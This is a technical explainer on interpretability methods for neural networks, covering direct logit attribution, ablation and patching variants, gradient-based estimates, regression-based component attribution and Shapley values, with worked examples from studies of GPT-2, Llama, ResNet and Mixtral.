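Direct contributions can also explain behaviour at the level of neurons. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They focused on Llama3-8B, which treats each number up to 1,000 as one token. They first used activation patching on prompts that the model answered correctly, and found that a few attention heads carried the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP blocks in the second half of the network produced the answer. When they replaced everything outside this circuit with average values, the circuit retained 96% of the model's performance, measured by the right answer's logit relative to the highest logit.

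An MLP block's output is a sum over its neurons, so each neuron makes its own direct contribution to the logit of every possible answer. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to achieve most of the model's arithmetic performance. Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. One, for example, is active in subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range.

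A few such rules together can determine the answer, though none can alone. As an invented example, suppose one neuron adds 1 to the score of every number from 150 to 180, another to every number ending in 8, and a third to every number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, the right answer to 226 − 68, scores 3. The real model combines many more neurons, with unequal contributions.

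To check how common the rules are, Nikankin and colleagues took the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator. They multiplied each neuron's activity on every pair of numbers by its effect on the correct result, then compared the prompts with the highest values to the prompts that a given rule should cover. With a threshold of 60% overlap, 91% of the neurons matched at least one rule. Some of them don't contribute to the answer directly. Neurons that respond to only one number in the pair often write information that later parts use.

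Removal experiments supported the account. Switching off all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on the prompts it covers by 29% on average, from a starting accuracy of 95%, and had a smaller effect on other prompts. The model still got many answers right because other rules also raised the correct number's score. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to the same prompt reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply.

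The model's mistakes are harder to explain. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct answers with 50 incorrect ones and found that the incorrect ones had more matching neurons on average, but that those neurons' total contribution to the right answer was slightly lower. This suggests that the model fails when the contributions are too weak. However, the total leaves out what the same neurons contribute to wrong answers, which also affects which number the model outputs.

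All four models date from 2024 or earlier and can represent a multi-digit number as one token. Nikankin and colleagues caution that a model that processes numbers digit by digit might work differently, so their results don't establish how current models do arithmetic.

### Why an exact sum is not a causal account

Each score holds the rest of the run fixed, so the scores add up exactly. But removing a part changes the rest of the run in at least three ways.

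Changing one part's output also changes the input to later parts. The part's total effect includes the results of that change, but its direct contribution does not. Niwa and colleagues' experiments on changing facts show how large this omission can be. They took the information that the last position had read from one year and inserted it into a run with another year. The right answer's lead differed between the two runs, and the insertion recovered 37–49% of that difference. When they held the MLP blocks at the last position to their old outputs, the same insertion recovered at most 1%. The heads that read the year therefore have a large influence on the answer through those MLP blocks but contribute almost nothing to it directly.

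Removing a part also changes the shared scale $\sigma$. Consider a simplified model that divides the final vector by its length, and let the right answer's unembedding vector be $(1, 0)$. Part $a$ writes $(3, 0)$ and part $b$ writes $(0, 4)$. The final vector is $(3, 4)$, with length 5, so the right answer's logit is $3/5 = 0.6$. Direct logit attribution assigns 0.6 to $a$ and 0 to $b$. But removing $b$ leaves the vector $(3, 0)$, with length 3, and raises the logit to 1, so $b$ was lowering it by 0.4.

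Baroni and colleagues measured this error in GPT-2 small. For 1,000 passages, they compared each head's score for the correct next token with its true direct effect, which they obtained by subtracting the head's output from the final vector and normalising again. The average gap was 49% of the average size of the true effect. They then retrained the model briefly while replacing each $\sigma$ with a constant, and the gap fell to zero. The retrained model's loss was 3.08, only slightly higher than the 3.01 of a model with the same extra training and ordinary normalisation.

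Some neurons act mainly through the scale $\sigma$. Baroni and colleagues examined three neurons in the last MLP block of GPT-2 Medium that affect all logits almost equally. Their direct contributions therefore barely change the probabilities. But replacing any one neuron's activity with its average increased the loss, because these neurons regulate the model's confidence by changing $\sigma$. In the version of the model with a constant $\sigma$, the replacements had no effect.

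A third problem is that later parts may erase what earlier ones wrote. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes a first-layer head in a four-layer model. Later parts remove most of this head's output from the residual stream. Suppose such a head adds 2 to Mary's lead and a later part subtracts 2 by erasing it. The list then shows one large contribution toward "Mary" and one against. But if we removed the head, the lead would stay the same, because the later part would have nothing to erase. The list correctly records what each part wrote, but it is misleading about which parts matter.

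These errors don't always change the conclusions. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) checked the scores of neurons in a late MLP block by altering only their direct paths to the output, a method that takes the normalisation into account. The results differed from the scores only in magnitude, and the effect of altering ten neurons together equalled the sum of their separate effects. This is a favourable case, because a late block has fewer later parts that can respond to it.

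In larger models, the scores may identify an important group of heads without ranking its members correctly. Gema and colleagues compared their ten highest-scoring heads with the ten that had the largest effects under activation patching. Only two heads appeared on both lists for Qwen3-8B, and three for Gemma-3-12B. They therefore claim only that the selected heads matter as a group.

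## Removing and replacing parts

To find out what would happen if a part behaved differently, the analyst has to change the part and run the model again. This is a controlled experiment. The prompt and the weights stay the same, the analyst overwrites one part's output, and every later part recomputes its own output from the altered stream. Let $m$ be the chosen measure, such as Mary's lead, and let $c \leftarrow v$ mean that the value $v$ overwrites part $c$. The part's total effect on prompt $x$ is then

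$$E_c(x) = m(x) - m(x;\, c \leftarrow v)$$

When we remove a part from a network, we have to put some value $v$ in its place, because the network can't run with a gap in it. The measured effect of removing the part therefore depends on $v$ as well as on the part.

### What goes in the part's place

Researchers mostly use one of five replacements. Here $c(x)$ is the part's normal output on prompt $x$.

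| Ablation | Replacement value $v$ | What the replacement keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Nothing the part wrote |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{x'}[c(x')]$, the average over a set of prompts | Whatever the part writes on every prompt |
| Resample | $c(x')$, from another prompt drawn at random | The same, plus details of the wrong prompt |
| Counterfactual | $c(\tilde x)$, from a contrast prompt matched to $x$ | Everything the part writes on both prompts |
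| Optimal | $a^*$, the constant that changes the output least | Whatever a single fixed value can preserve |

The counterfactual version is activation patching with a contrast prompt, and some researchers call it resample ablation too. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced the optimal version. Its constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;\, c \leftarrow a),\, M(x)\big)\big]$$

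where $M(x)$ is the intact model's output and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the altered output is from it, for example by KL divergence. No formula gives $a^*$ directly, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

Suppose a head adds 4 to the logit of every name on every prompt. Zero ablation lowers all those logits by 4. Mean and resample ablation change nothing, because the replacement is identical to the head's original output. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, conclude that these two methods delete only the information that varies across the prompts. They suggest zero ablation for researchers who want the IOI circuit to include the mechanism that decides to produce a name, and mean ablation for those who take that decision as given.

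Mean ablation can hide a part that matters, because it preserves whatever is constant in the part's output across the prompts. If the right answer were "Mary" on every prompt in the set, the average output of a head that copies "Mary" would still carry "Mary", and ablating the head would show no effect.

Miller and colleagues showed that the correct circuit depends on the type of ablation, even in a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program instead of training. The program outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One attention head needs to know the position of each character, which it gets through a connection from the input. Positions don't vary between inputs, so resampling this connection leaves the output unchanged, but zeroing it damages the output. An earlier benchmark had counted the connection as part of the true circuit, and three automatic search methods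 based on resampling had seemed to fail on it. All three recovered the circuit perfectly when Miller and colleagues had them search over connections and removed the position connection from the benchmark's circuit.

### Why an ablated part is not simply absent

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can harm the output. *Deletion* removes information about the prompt that later parts needed. *Spoofing* inserts false information, which makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. Only the harm from deletion measures how much the model relied on the part.

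Spoofing can inflate a head's score. In an invented example, a head always writes a value $h$ between 3 and 5, and a later neuron subtracts $\max(0,\, 3 - h)$ from the right answer's logit. The neuron subtracts nothing on real prompts, but setting $h$ to zero makes it subtract 3, even if nothing else in the model uses the head.

Mean ablation would avoid this problem, since the average lies between 3 and 5. But the average can also be a value that a part never produces. If another head writes −4 and 4 equally often, its mean is 0. Resampling always inserts a value that the part does produce, though not one that fits the rest of the run. A head resampled from a sentence about Alice may output "Alice" while the other heads are processing a sentence about Mary and John.

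Optimal ablation reduces spoofing as far as a fixed value can. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all insert a value that carries no information about the current prompt, so they remove the same amount of information. Inserting a random value does expected damage equal to the average over the possible constants, which can't be lower than the damage from the least damaging constant. Optimal ablation uses that constant, so it does the least damage of the four, and Li and Janson attribute any additional damage from the other three entirely to spoofing.

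For IOI in GPT-2 small, the damage under optimal ablation for the median head or MLP block was 33.0% of the damage under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 11.1% of that under zero ablation. If the damage under optimal ablation reflects the information lost, about two thirds of a typical mean-ablation score comes from something else.

The ranking of parts also depended on the ablation method. Li and Janson used counterfactual ablation as the reference, because a well-matched prompt should cause little spoofing. The rank correlation with this reference was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

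Low damage alone doesn't show that optimal ablation is right, since the method chooses its constant to minimise damage. The constant may also replace some of what the part contributes. In the set where every answer is "Mary", it could be fitted to make the model answer "Mary". The damage is a good lower bound on how much the model relies on the part for a given set of prompts, but we can infer little from it about other prompts.

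### Conclusions that change with the method

Zero ablation tends to make more parts look necessary. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a reduced model needed more of its components to perform well when the researchers zeroed the rest than when they replaced the rest with averages. This is probably because zeroing even an irrelevant part can disturb relevant ones in later layers.

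The score of a finished circuit can change even more. Wang and colleagues found that their IOI circuit kept 87% of the logit difference when they replaced the other heads with mean values. Miller and colleagues varied this test slightly by ablating single connections instead of whole heads, resampling instead of averaging, or ablating at every word position instead of only those outside the circuit. Some combinations of these changes gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%, where the circuit gives the wrong name the higher logit. Wang and colleagues might well have settled on a different circuit if they had started with one of these combinations.

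The result also depends on how the prompt is corrupted. To locate factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt and then restored the MLP outputs at the subject's last token, five layers at a time. The effect peaked sharply around layer 16 when they added random noise to the subject, but the peak almost vanished when they swapped the subject for a similar one. Across settings, noise gave a peak two to five times as high as swapping did. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, however, swapping numbers gave the sharper result.

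In the IOI task, a head in the first layer normally helps by detecting that a name has occurred before, but when Zhang and Nanda added noise to the repeated name, this head appeared to harm the model. Restoring the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name recovered the whole logit difference (104%) after a swap, but only 49% after noise. The noise had evidently disrupted the name movers in other ways that restoring these heads couldn't repair.

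Li and Janson tested the same kind of factual recall but replaced the subject with an optimal constant. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30–34 at the last word recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas with noise no group of five layers recovered more than 20.2%. Groups centred on layers 15–23 recovered less with the constant than with noise, averaging 1.7% and 7.0% respectively. Using noise therefore attributed some of the recovery to layers that seem to contribute little.

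### Patching in both directions

Activation patching needs a clean prompt, on which the behaviour occurs, and a corrupted prompt, on which it doesn't. *Noising* puts a part's corrupted value into the clean run and asks whether the behaviour breaks. *Denoising* puts the clean value into the corrupted run and asks whether the behaviour returns. Zhang and Nanda's experiments all use denoising, and they express the result as a share of the damage repaired:

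$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where LD is the logit difference. A score of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and a score of 1 means that it restored the behaviour completely.

The two directions detect different arrangements of parts. For example, two parts with values $a$ and $b$ might both be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and a model might combine them in one of three ways. AND outputs 1 only if both parts are 1, OR outputs 1 if at least one is, and an averaging ADDER outputs $(a+b)/2$.

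| Gate | Clean run | After noising one part | Corrupted run | After denoising one part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Noising one part, like removing one input in the earlier examples of interaction, breaks the AND gate but not the OR gate. Denoising one part is enough to restore an OR gate, but it has no effect on an AND gate because the other part is still corrupted. Only the ADDER gives the same result under noising and denoising.

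In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) state the general result that noising and denoising both recover complete ADDER gates, but only noising recovers complete AND gates and only denoising recovers complete OR gates. (Their ADDER is a plain sum, which differs from the average only in scale.) Most methods for finding circuits rely on noising, so they tend to miss parts that can substitute for one another.

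How much of an OR gate a removal method misses depends on how it searches. A method that removes parts one after another will discard one half of the gate, because the output doesn't change, and keep the other half, because removing that as well would change the output. A method that scores each part separately in the intact model misses both halves, because removing either one alone has no effect.

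Chen and colleagues therefore run both searches and compare the results. They assign connections found only by noising to AND gates, those found only by denoising to OR gates, and those found by both to ADDER gates. This works only if the two searches are equally strict. If one accepts weaker connections than the other, it alone will find some ADDER connections, which will then be mislabelled as AND or OR. Parts in a real model also take many values besides 0 and 1, so the gates describe it only approximately.

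The labels also depend on which prompt we call clean. Suppose the corrupted prompt is also an ordinary IOI sentence, whose right answer is "John". Copying a value from it into the Mary run is noising if we call the Mary prompt clean, and denoising if we call the John prompt clean. If the model prefers "Mary" only when both parts carry their Mary values, it prefers "John" whenever either part carries its John value, so the same two parts form an AND gate for "Mary" and an OR gate for "John".

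AND gates may help to explain why joint patches in GPT-2 XL had larger effects than the separate patches combined. Zhang and Nanda denoised groups of 3, 5 and 10 neighbouring MLP layers and found that the peak effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects, respectively. They suggest that the layers may together carry out a step that none can carry out alone, or that patching them all may stop corrupted information from re-entering between them.

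### Following a single route

Patching a part's output changes the input of every later part, so the result doesn't reveal which of them passed the effect on. *Path patching* restricts the change to a chosen route. For a route from part $a$ to a later part $b$, the analyst alters only what $b$ reads. If $r_b$ is the stream that $b$ normally reads, the altered version is

$$r_b' = r_b - a(x) + a(\tilde x)$$

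with $\tilde x$ the corrupted prompt. All other parts that read $a$ keep their clean input, including those between $a$ and $b$. Part $b$ then recomputes its output, and everything after it responds as usual. In this way an analyst can test whether one of the heads that steer attention away from "John" acts through a particular name mover.

Zhang and Nanda consider this precision necessary for finding the whole IOI circuit, because they missed important parts of it when they patched whole heads. But it requires many more experiments, since GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLP blocks but 11,611 connections between them and the input and output. The number of connections rises to 32,491 if we separately count the inputs a head uses to choose where to attend and the input it copies.

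Miller and colleagues describe a still finer method that separates every complete route from input to output. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a route can pass through any one of the 12 heads or skip them all, then pass through the MLP block or skip it, which makes 26 options. Over 12 layers, that gives about $10^{17}$ routes, without counting word positions. Causal scrubbing, a strict test of a finished explanation, works with routes of this kind, but there are too many to test them all.

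### Estimating patches from gradients

Even patching whole parts takes a lot of computation in a large model, since each part needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that Chinchilla 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. To reduce the number of runs, researchers can ablate many parts at random and fit a regression to the results, or estimate the effect of every patch from the model's gradients.

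*Attribution patching* treats the model as a straight line near the clean run:

$$\hat I_c = \big(c(\tilde x) - c(x)\big)\cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial c}\bigg|_{x}$$

The estimated effect of a patch is the change it would make to the part, multiplied by the sensitivity of the measure to a tiny change in that part. Two forward runs, one on each prompt, give the activity of all parts, and one backward run gives all the sensitivities.

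Attribution patching makes a linear estimate, which is inaccurate where the model is sharply nonlinear. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions, and the softmax turns a score $s$ into a weight of $1/(1+e^{-s})$ on the first. The clean score is 5 and the corrupted score is −5, so patching lowers the weight from 0.993 to 0.007, a change of −0.987. This moves nearly all of the head's attention to the other position. But the gradient at 5 is only 0.0066, because the weight is already close to its maximum. Attribution patching multiplies this gradient by the change in score, −10, and estimates a change of −0.066, about a fifteenth of the true value.

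Kramár and colleagues found many errors of this kind in Pythia-12B. Their improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly and applies the straight-line estimate only to the rest of the model. Doing this for all heads together takes less compute than two further forward runs.

They also identified errors from cancellation. For example, if a part raises the measure by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later parts, its true effect is 1. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large, the estimated total is $10 - 9.9 = 0.1$. AtP\* guards against this by repeating the backward run once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averaging the absolute values of the estimates. A cancellation that depends on one layer then disappears in at least one of the repeats.

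Neither repair makes the estimates exact, so Kramár and colleagues use them only to rank the parts. They then actually patch the parts in that order, which removes false positives. To look for parts that were ranked too low, they patch random subsets of the remaining parts and calculate how large any undetected effect could still be.

*EAP-IG* (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) scores connections, and it handles curvature by averaging gradients at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs instead of using the gradient at one point. In the example above, averaging the gradients at scores of −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5 gives an estimate of −0.980, close to the true −0.987. Each extra point requires another forward and backward run, and the intermediate runs may be unusual because a vector halfway between two names doesn't correspond to any real word.

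*Relevance patching* keeps the difference between the two activations but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for passing an output score back through a network. These coefficients are designed to be less erratic than raw gradients. Relevance patching takes about as much compute as attribution patching, but its accuracy depends on how well the rules suit the model.

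Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) use no contrast prompt in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. They record one forward run, hold the non-linear parts at their recorded behaviour, and send the answer's unembedding vector backwards through the resulting linear model. The scores include indirect effects that direct logit attribution leaves out. However, the analyst must choose how much weight to give each route through a head or neuron, and because of their softmax approximation, the scores no longer add up to the output.

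All these estimates take less compute than the patches they approximate, but they still test parts one at a time, so they miss some of the same interactions. When both inputs to an OR gate are active, a small change to either one doesn't change the output, so its gradient is zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that gradient methods miss OR gates entirely under noising and AND gates entirely under denoising.

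### When patching and ablation disagree

Suppose a part contributes 5 to the logit difference on prompt A and 4 on prompt B, and no later part responds to it. Patching its value from A into B raises the logit difference on B by 1, while zeroing it on B lowers the logit difference by 4. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) gives the general rule that, for such a part, patching measures the contrast between two prompts, zero ablation measures the absolute level on one of them, and neither limits how large the other can be.

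Khemais compared patching with setting parts to zero on the same circuits in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. He used five pairs of IOI sentences, with the two people swapping roles within each pair. For each pair, he searched 364 heads and MLP blocks and selected six whose clean values best restored the original answer when patched jointly into the other sentence. He then set the same six to zero.

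| Names | Share restored by patching | Gap between patching and ablation effects | Difference between the two sentences left after zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary/John | 1.000 | 0.678 | 0.245 |
| Alice/Bob | 0.963 | 0.489 | 0.224 |
| Sarah/Tom | 0.999 | 0.546 | 0.168 |
| Anna/Mike | 1.000 | 0.852 | 0.761 |
| Lucy/Sam | 0.673 | 0.224 | 0.396 |

Patching and zeroing the same parts never had matching effects. The difference was most striking for the Anna/Mike pair, where patching six parts restored the answer completely but zeroing them left 76% of the original difference between the sentences. Those parts were enough to produce the behaviour but largely unnecessary for it. An OR-like arrangement with other parts would explain this, although Khemais did not test for one.

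The patches put real values into a corrupted run (denoising), while the ablations put zeros into a clean run. The comparison changes both the direction and the replacement value, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from each. Khemais describes the overall results as mixed, and five sentence pairs for one task in one model are too few to show how large the gap usually is.

### Matched controls

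Removing almost any large enough set of parts will damage a model, so a drop in performance means little without a comparison. The basic control is a random set of the same size, ablated in the same way. Drawing many random sets is better than drawing one, because a single set may happen to include an important part.

Jantsch and colleagues' tests on input words show how much a random baseline can change the interpretation of a score. They kept only the words that a method rated most important, blanked the others, and scored how well the model still predicted the right answer. On film reviews, last-layer attention scored 91.57, but random words scored 85.93. Their own method scored 99.51. On a reading-comprehension task, a simple gradient method scored 46.68, which was worse than the 52.39 for random words.

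The random parts should also come from the same layers as the parts under study. Removing an early part can disturb more of the parts after it, and some early parts matter for nearly everything the model does. Zhang and Nanda note that the first MLP block in GPT-2 has a large effect whatever the task. Removing a control set that included this block would do great damage, and removing one drawn from late layers might do hardly any, for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. It is also sensible to match the kind of part, since removing an MLP block is not comparable to removing an attention head.

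Matching the random heads to the chosen ones by size and layer is sometimes not enough. If an analyst picks heads because they contribute strongly to the answer, removing any other strong heads might do similar damage. The random heads should then match the chosen ones in contribution too, as they did in Niwa and colleagues' study of facts that change over time.

*Held-out prompts* guard against mistaking chance for a real effect. An analyst who tests hundreds of heads and keeps the highest scorers will keep some that scored well partly by chance, and scoring them again on the same prompts will repeat the inflated scores. The risk is greater with optimal ablation because it also fits its replacement values to the prompts. In their work on factual recall, Li and Janson fitted these values on 60% of the prompts and measured the effects on the other 40%. Prompts built from the same templates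 still share wording, so holding out entire templates would be a stricter test.

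## Predicting the effect of removing many parts at once

If the contributions of a network's parts add up, scores for single parts should predict the effect of removing a group of them. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, turn this into a prediction task. For an input $z$, let $f(z, R)$ be the network's output after ablating the set of parts $R$. A *component model* is a function that takes $R$ and estimates $f(z, R)$ without running the network. A table of all the outputs would be too large to build, because even the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form about $2 \times 10^{43}$ sets.

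The network itself would be a perfect component model, but it would explain nothing, so Shah and colleagues look for a much simpler function. In the linear case, which they call *component attribution*, each part $i$ has a score $w_i$, and the prediction is

$$g(R) = b + \sum_{i \notin R} w_i$$

where $b$ is a constant. Removing a set of parts lowers the prediction by the sum of their scores. The scores apply to one input only, so a second image needs its own set. Zhang and colleagues note that other researchers use the same linear form to explain outputs by input features or by training examples, and that for components it leaves out how the parts relate to one another.

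### Fitting scores to random removals

Shah and colleagues estimate the scores with a method called COAR (component attribution via regression), which needs only forward runs of the network:

1. Choose a number to predict. For image classifiers they use the *margin*, the right class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class. It resembles the logit difference, except that ablation can change which wrong class is the strongest.
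2. Pick a fixed share of the parts at random, set their weights to zero, run the network on the input and record the margin.
3. Repeat this many thousands of times with new random sets, then choose the $w_i$ and $b$ that minimise the squared error of the predictions.
4. Remove further random sets that the regression has not seen, and calculate the correlation between the predicted and true margins.

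They applied this to three image classifiers and two language models. A *filter* in the table is a small group of weights that detects one pattern anywhere in an image.

| Model and data | One part | Number of parts | Share removed per run | Runs per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (small photos, 10 classes) | Filter | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet (photos, 1,000 classes) | Filter | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 |
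| Vision transformer on ImageNet | Row of a weight matrix | 82,944 | 5% | 200,000 |
| GPT-2 small on short stories | Weight vector | 64,512 | 2.5% | 200,000 |
| Phi-2 on yes/no reading questions | Block of 10 weight vectors | 55,552 | 2.5% | 100,000 |

The method zeroes the weights, so the scores measure the effects of zero ablation, including any harm from values the network never normally produces. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the method also works with a milder ablation that only scales the parts down.

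### How accurate the predictions are

When 1,136 of ResNet-50's filters (5%) were removed at a time, the correlation between predicted and true margins averaged 0.65. The best of four alternative methods, which removed each filter on its own and added up the effects, had a correlation of 0.34.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance that the predictions account for, after the best possible rescaling. A correlation of 0.65 means about 42% of the variance, and 0.34 means about 12%. COAR is much better than adding up the effects of single removals, but it still leaves more than half of the variation between random removals unexplained. Correlation also ignores constant errors and errors of scale, so the predicted margins could all be too high even when the scores distinguish more harmful removals from less harmful ones well.

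The scores for ResNet-50 probably contain some error, because the regression had fewer than five runs for each unknown score. That error may account for part of the unexplained 58% of the variance, with interactions between filters accounting for the rest. ResNet-18 had more than 20 runs per score, and its correlation was 0.74, or 55% of the variance. Using a fifth of those runs lowered the correlation by only about 0.05, which suggests that most of the remaining variance does come from interactions between filters.

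COAR's advantage over single removals doesn't depend on using more runs. On ResNet-50 it still did better with a fifth of its runs, about 20,000, which is fewer than the 22,720 needed to remove every filter once.

The results for language models were similar. For GPT-2 small, Shah and colleagues averaged the margin of the correct next token over a whole story, and the correlation was 0.85 when they removed 2.5% of the parts. For Phi-2, where the output was a single yes/no answer to each question, it was 0.66. GPT-2's output may be easier to predict because averaging over many tokens partly cancels out the quirks of single tokens, so the gap doesn't show that GPT-2 is more additive than Phi-2.

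### Why random removals predict better than single ones

Removing a single part shows its effect when every other part is present. But when 1,136 filters are missing, a filter may have lost a substitute or another filter it needs to have any effect. COAR measures each part's average effect in networks that are already damaged like this, and predicts the behaviour of networks with the same amount of damage. It fits its scores by least squares, so with enough runs, no other additive scores could correlate better with the results of removals of that size.

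Chen and colleagues look for AND, OR and averaging ADDER gates in circuits, and these gates show how a part's score depends on the amount of damage. Suppose a gate has two parts and outputs 1 when both are present. The table gives the average drop in output from removing one part, given the probability that the other is missing.

| Probability that the other part is missing | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
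| 0% (single removal) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 15% | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Removing one of the two parts of an AND gate changes the output only if the other part is still present, so each part's score falls as more of the network is removed. In an OR gate, removing one part changes the output only if the other is already gone, so each part's score rises. Only the parts of an ADDER have a score that stays the same regardless of how much is removed.

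We should therefore expect the predictions to worsen when the share removed differs from the share used to fit the scores. On CIFAR-10, Shah and colleagues fitted the scores with 10% of the filters removed. The correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.70 when they removed 12.5%, and to 0.68 when they removed 15%. On ResNet-50, the scores they fitted at 5% predicted the effects of small removals better than those fitted at 10%, but predicted the effects of large removals worse. Shah and colleagues suggest that a linear function may be too simple to capture how the output depends on the parts.

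### Choosing parts to remove

The scores can also guide changes to a model. To make ResNet-50 worse at recognising chain-link fences, Shah and colleagues calculated every filter's scores on 10 pictures of fences and 50 random pictures. They looked for filters whose average score was much higher on the fences, relative to how much the scores varied. Removing eight of the 22,720 filters reduced accuracy on the fence class from 66% to 20% and left overall accuracy almost unchanged.

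Another edit reduced a bias in a classifier of celebrity photos, which had learned to associate blond hair with women and classified only 47% of blond men correctly. Removing 26 filters raised this to 85% but lowered overall test accuracy by 5%.

These edits are good evidence that the scores identify filters with specific effects, but weaker evidence of additivity. An edit only requires the scores to pick out a few extreme filters, so it could work well even if the scores were bad at predicting the effect of removing a thousand filters.

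Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, assume that only a few attention heads matter for a given ability and that their effects roughly add up. They treat all interactions between heads as noise. They remove random sets of heads and fit the resulting scores with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most of the heads' estimated effects to zero. The method can therefore work with far fewer runs than there are heads.

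Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads. Bair and colleagues tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found five important heads by measuring accuracy with each of only 100 random sets of heads removed. Across three repeats, removing the five heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by an average of 41 percentage points, while accuracy on general language tests fell by about 1 point. In Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K accuracy fell by 60 points. Two heads caused most of the loss in Llama, and Nikankin and colleagues had already found that these heads attend to the two numbers in an arithmetic problem.

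Interactions still affected the choice of heads. Bair and colleagues compared two slower searches that remove heads individually. One selects the five heads with the largest individual effects. The other removes the most important head, remeasures the rest without it, and repeats. Remeasuring did more damage to all four abilities they compared. On a test of whether the model would swear, accuracy fell by 88 points with remeasuring and 60 without it. However, the repeated search needed 5,120 measurements, while the regression reduced accuracy on the swearing test by 85 points using 200.

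### The Shapley value

COAR's scores depend on the share of parts removed in each run. The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s for dividing the gains of a game among its players, averages over all shares. Imagine ablating every part of a network and then restoring the parts one by one in a random order. A part's Shapley value is the average change in the output at the moment it returns:

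$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \big[ V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S) \big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of parts, $S$ is the set of parts restored before part $i$, and $V(S)$ is the output when only the parts in $S$ are intact.

*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) lists four properties that only the Shapley value has in combination. The parts' values add up to their combined effect. Two parts that contribute equally to every set of parts receive the same value, and a part that never changes the output receives zero. If the output is the sum of two measures, each part's value is the sum of its values for those measures.

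*Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* uses an orchestra to illustrate how Shapley values differ from the effects of single removals. If one violinist is absent, the other string players usually cover for her, so removing players one at a time would make each one seem unimportant. Each player's Shapley value is also fairly small, but the values across the string section can have a large sum, because the music would suffer badly without the whole section.

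An exact calculation is impossible for most networks, because it needs the output for all $2^n$ subsets of the parts. Researchers instead average over a random sample of orders. If they only want the most important parts, they can reduce the number of runs further by treating the problem as a *multi-armed bandit*. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) describes an algorithm that keeps a margin of error for every neuron's estimate and samples only the neurons that might still fall on either side of the cut-off for the top group. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) used such an algorithm on Inception-v3, an image classifier, and found that removing the 30 filters with the highest values effectively destroyed its accuracy on ImageNet.

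### From brain lesions to language models

Biologists had already faced the same problem. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* notes that most studies disable one gene or neuron at a time and often see little effect. In genetics, this may be because a duplicate gene or an alternative pathway does the same job. Keinan and colleagues had developed *multi-perturbation Shapley analysis*, which estimates Shapley values from experiments that disable several elements together. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* later applied it to brain regions damaged by strokes, and *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* applied it to all the neurons and connections of an artificial network.

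Dixit and colleagues extended the analysis to the language model Mixtral 8x7B. Each of its 32 layers contains eight *experts*, which are alternative MLP blocks, and the model uses two of them for each token. They sampled 1,000 orders of the 256 experts. Restoring the experts one by one in each order meant testing up to 256,000 versions of the model, and the analysis took almost nine days on one A100 graphics processor.

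The values were calculated on sums and multiplications, then tested on the word problems in GSM8K, where the intact model scored about 65%. Removing the 70 experts with the lowest values reduced accuracy by 14%, and removing just one of those with the highest values reduced it by about as much. Without the top 40, the model solved none of the problems. The values therefore carried over from simple arithmetic to word problems, at least well enough to separate important experts from unimportant ones.

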